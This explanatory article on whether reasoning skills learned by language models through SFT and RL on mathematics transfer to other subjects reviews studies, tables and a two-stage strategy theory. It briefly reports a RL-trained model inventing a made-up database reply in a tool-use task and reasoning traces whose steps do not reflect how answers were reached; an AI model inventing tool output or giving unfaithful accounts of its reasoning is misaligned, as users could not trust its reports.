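The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more concerned with trust. She told Quanta that people want the right answer for the right reason, especially where results are harder to check than in fields like mathematics and programming. For a single proof, it doesn't matter much how the model found it. Mathematicians often guess a theorem before they can prove it, and a proof they write afterwards is no less valid. How the model reached its answer matters more when nobody can check that answer or when a user wants to know whether the model will get the next problem right. A model that relied on memory or a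 hint may fail without that help, even if its last trace was perfect.

The most detailed experiments used small models, and every researcher Quanta interviewed acknowledged that negative results about such models may not apply to the strongest ones. The evidence on size is mixed. Replacing a step affected Qwen3-4B more reliably than Qwen3-1.7B, and Zhao and colleagues generally found fewer decorative steps in larger models. But over a third of Kimi-K2.6's steps still had almost no effect. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their raw traces. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary of the trace that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

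## Transfer to tasks outside the training set

A model that reasons well on the problems it trained on may do badly on others. How badly depends on how the new problems differ. Suppose a developer trains a model on equations that take up to five operations to solve. Four kinds of new task would test it in different ways:

- **A longer problem:** an equation that takes ten operations.
- **A new combination of known skills:** an equation with fractions, if the training set contained equations and fractions but never both together.
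- **Another subject:** a syllogism, or a computer program with a fault in it.
- **A task without a checkable answer:** whether a contract permits a late delivery.

A change in length is the mildest of the four. The small transformers that Nadgir and colleagues trained could follow longer paths than any they were trained on, provided they wrote out their state at each step. The other three changes are harder for models to handle, and people also find them hard.

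### What a logic course does for people

In 1986 Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver gave people 40 hours of training in the logic of "if... then" statements, then tested them on four versions of Wason's card task. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, report that the training covered the inferences the task calls for but produced no significant improvement. They add that the result is hard to interpret, because the four versions had different settings and psychologists now doubt that the task measures conditional reasoning.

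Rules with a practical purpose seem to carry over better. Cheng and Holyoak argue in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (1985) that people reason about realistic situations with rules tied to goals, such as the rule that anyone who wants to do something must first meet a condition. Presenting the card task as a question of permission helped people with no experience of the particular situation. According to a grant summary on Grantome, teaching people such rules improved their reasoning both immediately and a week or two later, while teaching formal rules did not help even immediately.

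Training in statistics also transfers fairly well. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) briefly taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Afterwards, the participants used statistical reasoning more often and more skilfully. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and found that training in psychology and medicine had large effects on reasoning.

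The effects of studying mathematics are less clear. Cresswell and Speelman (2020), in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, found that people with more mathematical training generally solved more of 11 reasoning tasks, but good reasoners may simply stay in mathematics for longer. Attridge and Inglis followed 44 mathematics students and 38 literature students in England for a year, starting at about age 16. The mathematics students' judgments of "if... then" arguments changed more, although their course taught no logic. (Of 929 examination questions, one contained an "if... then" sentence.)

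However, they moved towards reading "if p then q" as irrelevant whenever p is false. Someone who reads a rule this way correctly refuses to infer p from q, but may also fail to infer "not p" from "not q". In the card task, that person could easily overlook the 7. *Helping Reasoners Succeed in the Wason Selection Task* (Rossi, Cassotti and colleagues, 2015) similarly describes training that discourages the tempting choice without necessarily leading people to the logical one.

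It would therefore be unfair to expect a model's training to carry over everywhere. A student's training doesn't.

### New combinations of familiar steps

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, tested new combinations of 24 invented operations on strings of letters. For example, reversing "cat" and then doubling every letter gives "ttaacc". The problems also varied in which earlier results each operation used. They first trained a model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct traces, then by reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward for the right final string.

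RL helped most with new combinations of operations. In one experiment, it raised accuracy on familiar chains of three operations from 83% to 98%, and on unfamiliar ones from 22% to 55%. SFT had evidently taught the model to reproduce familiar chains much better than to perform the separate steps.

The choice of RL problems also mattered. The researchers tested a model trained on chains of three operations on unfamiliar chains of four. It solved 4.8% of them before RL, 14.8% after RL on single operations, and 42.6% after the same amount of RL on chains of three. In another test, they removed a third of the operations from the RL problems. Adding these back as isolated exercises improved accuracy on longer chains only a little, but adding back chains that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy.

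SFT still had to introduce the operations. When the researchers left four of them out of the SFT examples, final accuracy on unfamiliar chains of three was 36% instead of 55%, although the RL problems used every operation. Results were best when SFT covered all the operations and the model then used RL to practise combinations that were not in the SFT examples.

These are artificial tasks, and 42.6% is not a high score. If errors are independent, it corresponds to about 81% accuracy per operation, which is far too low for a long argument. But the experiment shows that a reward for correct answers can teach a model to reuse steps in an order it has never seen, and that practising the steps separately works much less well.

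### From mathematics to other tasks

Most reasoning models train heavily on mathematics because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 such models to see whether the benefits spread. They measured this with a transferability index. For a group of tests g, let

ΔR(g) = the average of (new score − base score) / base score

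The index compares this with the same average for mathematics:

TI(g) = 100 × ΔR(g) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means that scores on the other tests rose half as much, in relative terms, as scores on mathematics. A negative index means that scores on the other tests fell.

Models trained with RL consistently had higher indices than those trained with SFT. Because those models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with SFT on traces from a larger Qwen model, and the other with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. The table gives percentage scores on four tests that need little reasoning.

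| Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (detecting false information) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RL copy's relative gains were 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 51.6%. Its average gain in mathematics was 175.9%, so its index was 100 × 51.6/175.9 = 29.3. The SFT copy's index was −41.2.

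The contrast is real, since the RL copy improved on every test, while the first SFT copy got worse on all of them. The index is less trustworthy. CoQA accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the RL copy's average gain because the base score on it was so low. Without CoQA, the RL copy's index would be less than 5. A small gain in mathematics can also distort the index. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without long reasoning, lost 45% on average on these four tests, compared with 65% for the first SFT copy. Yet its index was −250.2, because its mathematics scores had risen by only 18%.

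One reason RL does less damage is that the model learns from its own writing, so its habits change less. Huan and colleagues asked the RL and SFT copies of a model for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. They checked how the base model would have ranked each token in the replies. The rankings differed for 14 tokens in the RL copy's reply and 158 in the SFT copy's, which included "Hmm" and many repetitions of "Wait". The SFT copy wrote the email as if it were struggling with a mathematics problem, a style it had learned in training.

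SFT doesn't always have this effect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, tested LIMO, a model trained on 817 long mathematical traces. Its scores rose by a relative 10.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.8% on LogiQA, a test of logic. By contrast, fine-tuning another model on a large set of short solutions lowered its GPQA score from 30.0% to 27.9%, even though half the training examples were ordinary conversations. Huan and colleagues' model had far more opportunity than LIMO to lose other skills, because they trained a base model on tens of thousands of examples, while LIMO's developers used few examples and started from a model that could already follow instructions.

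Average scores can also hide uneven changes. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, separately tested calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding faults. SFT often improved one or two of these skills, such as calculating or finding faults, while others fell below the base model's level. RL produced a more balanced profile. After training on mathematics, neither method helped much on tasks that needed little reasoning.

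### Training on one subject at a time

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, each on 5,000 problems from one subject. Training on logic helped with mathematics, but training on mathematics did not help with logic. If RL taught a general ability to reason, training on either subject should help with the other.

The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights." If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her claim that he is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. So Ben is a knave, and Ann is a knight because she told the truth. The solver has to make an assumption, work out what follows and reject the assumption if it leads to a contradiction.

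The table gives percentage accuracy at the beginning and end of training.

| Training subject | MATH500 | GPQA | Knights and knaves | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Knights and knaves | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Other puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

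Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics hardly improved performance on the puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model's original training included a lot of mathematics but too few logic puzzles for it to develop much ability at them. Almost any RL, they think, would therefore bring out its mathematical ability.

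Some of the shared improvement may come simply from learning to give answers that the grader could read. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but every copy began at around 10%. The model must often have failed to give a readable answer. Any kind of RL would correct that, and the mathematics copy still ended below 25%.

The results in the last column are the most discouraging for teaching logic in general. The copy that solved nearly every knights-and-knaves problem solved only 6.2% of the other puzzles. BERT's success was similarly limited to one source of logic puzzles, although BERT, unlike this model, did not write out its reasoning.

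The order of training also affected scores. A copy trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA. Training it on mathematics afterwards reduced its score to 25.4%, whereas training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%. Mixing mathematics, science and logic problems avoided most of this interference.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found much the same pattern with six subjects and larger models. Training on other subjects improved results in mathematics, programming and science, though in mathematics and programming it helped mainly with the easier tests. Logic, predicting a program's output and reading tables improved substantially only when the models were trained on those tasks. They also attribute the difference to the models' pretraining data, which is plausible, but neither group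 tested this by changing that data.

Training on harder problems didn't always improve performance. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model mainly on difficult mathematics problems instead of a full range of difficulty, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a set of easy programming problems fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. They also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which had been trained on mathematics. It scored 47.5% on the AIME and 0.5% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Their own model of the same size, which had been trained on such puzzles, scored 34.9% on the AIME and 45.2% on the puzzles. The puzzle test gives partial credit, so a score of 0.5% suggests that the mathematics model rarely produced a usable answer.

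Results from *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate and check problems, look more encouraging. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on one category of problem. Training on algorithms raised accuracy on algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and on geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic raised accuracy on graph problems from 19.8% to 28.9%. Accuracy fell slightly in some cases, such as from 6.5% to 4.2% on visual patterns after training on algebra.

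The oddest result came from a related experiment with games. A model trained on some games solved only 3.3% of the problems in a game it hadn't practised, but its accuracy on algebra rose by 21.8 points. The training probably brought out algebra the model already knew rather than teaching it new algebra, since the model solved so few problems even in another game. This would agree with the other two studies.

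### The same problems, two different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues showed in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) that what transfers depends just as much on the starting model as on the subjects used in training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues. The table gives some of the scores before and after training, in per cent.

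| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

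The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Both models got worse on four others, including two that test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Model family may not explain the difference between Gemma and Qwen. Google had already fine-tuned this version of Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model with more room to improve from any training. Gemma also improved only slightly in mathematics, so there was less improvement to transfer to other tasks.

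RL can give different results even from the same starting model. Huan and colleagues' RL copy of Qwen improved slightly on IFEval and HaluEval, whereas this one lost more than six points on each. The training runs differed, and Huan and colleagues' copy also learned much more mathematics, reaching 55.7% on the 2024 AIME. One run is therefore not enough to show that RL preserves a model's other abilities.

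SFT was again more damaging. After training on 40,000 traces from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests and Qwen on only 10, perhaps because the teacher's style was closer to Qwen's own. Some of these losses look worse than they are. Both models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, which asks for "yes" or "no", so they can't have been giving answers in a form that could be scored. Some other tests had a limit of only 4,096 tokens, which a long trace could use up before the model reached an answer.

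Individual responses show how a model can improve at mathematics but do worse on other tasks. In one ToolUse problem, the model must get five facts about axolotls. The base model correctly makes a single database request. The RL-trained Qwen makes the same request, but then generates a made-up reply and repeats the request several times, which makes its response wrong.

### Fewer routes to an answer

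Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen's responses to 240 problems before and after RL to find out what had changed, using 16 responses per problem from each version. A language model sorted the responses into routes. Two responses follow the same route if they represent the problem in the same way and rely on the same main idea, even if one contains a mistake. For example, using algebra and trying every possibility are different routes.

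After RL, the average number of routes per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For example, in one programming problem, the task is to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. Of the base model's 16 responses, eight used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 responses used binary search.

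After RL, 487 of the model's 3,840 responses (12.7%) followed a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same problem. In another programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of matches, while 11 of the 16 RL responses used binary search.

The base model might also have found these routes if it had been sampled more. If it takes a route 5% of the time, the chance of not seeing it in 16 responses is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. A second set of 16 base responses would also contain some routes missing from the first, and knowing how many would make the 12.7% figure easier to interpret. Genuinely new routes could still arise in the way Kong and colleagues describe, since the model already knew binary search and might have learned to apply it in a new place.

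### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these changes with a simple mathematical model that divides reasoning into two stages. A language model first chooses a strategy z for the problem x, then uses it to produce an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

RL makes strategies that succeed on the training problems more likely, both on those problems and on others that the model represents similarly. Let c be the similarity between a training problem and a new one, where 0 means unrelated. If training multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by k on the training problem, it multiplies them by kᶜ on the new one.

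Suppose, for example, that the training problem is easy to solve with an equation, but listing every possibility would take too long. The base model tries the two strategies equally often, and RL raises the odds of using an equation from 1:1 to 19:1. The new problem is a puzzle with no useful equation, so the solver has to list the possibilities. The base model does this 80% of the time, so its odds of using an equation are 1:4.

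If c is 1, training multiplies those odds by 19, which makes them 19 to 4. The model then lists the possibilities in 4 of every 23 attempts, or 17%. If 90% of its lists contain no mistakes, its accuracy falls from 72% to 16%. If c is 0.5, training multiplies the odds by only √19, or 4.36, and accuracy falls to 43%.

In another puzzle with the same starting odds, only an equation works. With c equal to 1 and the same 90% success rate, accuracy rises from 18% to 74%. So one round of training can greatly improve accuracy on one task and ruin it on another, even though the model has learned no new strategy and carries out both old ones as well as before.

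The theory predicts that, with enough training, a model will keep only the strategies with the most support from the training problems, in the same relative proportions as before training. If none of them works on a new task, the model fails completely. SFT narrows the choice further because it supports only the strategies that the teacher happened to demonstrate, while RL supports every strategy that reached the right answer.

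The theory fits the results well, but it assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show that RL never creates new ones. The researchers also didn't measure c for real tasks, so they can explain why ToolUse got worse for Qwen but could not have predicted it. A simple test of the theory is to name the right strategy in the prompt. If the model has kept the skill and merely stopped choosing it, this should restore most of the lost accuracy.

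The same mathematics is relevant to the dispute over whether RL reduces the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. In the example, a model with 16% accuracy would still solve the first puzzle at least once in 16 attempts about 93% of the time. The solution would disappear from a large sample only if training suppressed it much more strongly. RL can also make a rare strategy common enough to appear in such a sample.

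Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both effects with 1,024 attempts per problem. On BoxNet, a difficult task from *Reasoning Gym*, mathematical training raised the share of problems Qwen solved at least once from 34% to 51%. The number solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 on the 2024 AIME and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 AIME. The AIME changes are too small to mean much, because three of the four problems involved were solved in only one to three of the 1,024 attempts.

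One programming problem gives much better evidence of a lost strategy. The task is to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Comparing every pair takes too long, but a program that sorts the list first can finish in time. The base model solved the problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics and programming together, every program the model wrote ran out of time, even though its average accuracy on the whole set of programming problems had risen from 19.7% to 31.6%.

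### Arguments without an answer key

Almost all these tests have an answer key or a program that marks the responses. They cover several subjects, but they provide little evidence about transfer to law, ethics or philosophy, where the purpose of an answer is often to make an argument.

Suppose a contract requires delivery within 30 days of an order, and the buyer changes the order on day 10. Does the 30-day period start again? A careful answer has to state which rule governs changes, decide whether this change amounts to a new order, and address any clause that supports the opposite conclusion. Two good lawyers might do all this and still disagree. A program that rewarded a model for answering "yes" would teach it that answer without teaching it how to argue for it.

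Developers can make grading slightly less strict. For science questions, Cheng, Hao and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether a free-form response matched a reference answer. This allows different wording but still requires a reference answer that everyone accepts. Language models grade mathematical proofs unreliably, even though proofs have a much clearer standard of validity than legal arguments do.

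The available evidence is indirect and mixed. Anthropic's training on advice about ethical dilemmas carried over to situations where Claude had to act, but that training was already about ethics. Mathematical training did not reliably improve judgment in the October 2026 experiments. In one HaluEval question, the background text dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846, and the model has to judge the claim that another magazine, *First for Women*, started earlier. The base version of Qwen correctly rejected the claim, but the version trained with RL on mathematics accepted it.

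The two-stage theory suggests which habits might transfer from mathematics to other tasks. A model that learns to state its assumptions and consider every case could use both habits on the contract. Substituting an answer back into an equation and testing a formula on small numbers have no counterpart there.

Research on people suggests a more promising kind of practice. People who learned general rules about permissions and obligations, which make up much of the law, reasoned better afterwards. Developers could invent thousands of regulations, have a program work out what each one permits, and train a model to reason from them. Lawyers could then test whether the training transferred by grading the model's arguments about real contracts from before and after training, without knowing which were which.
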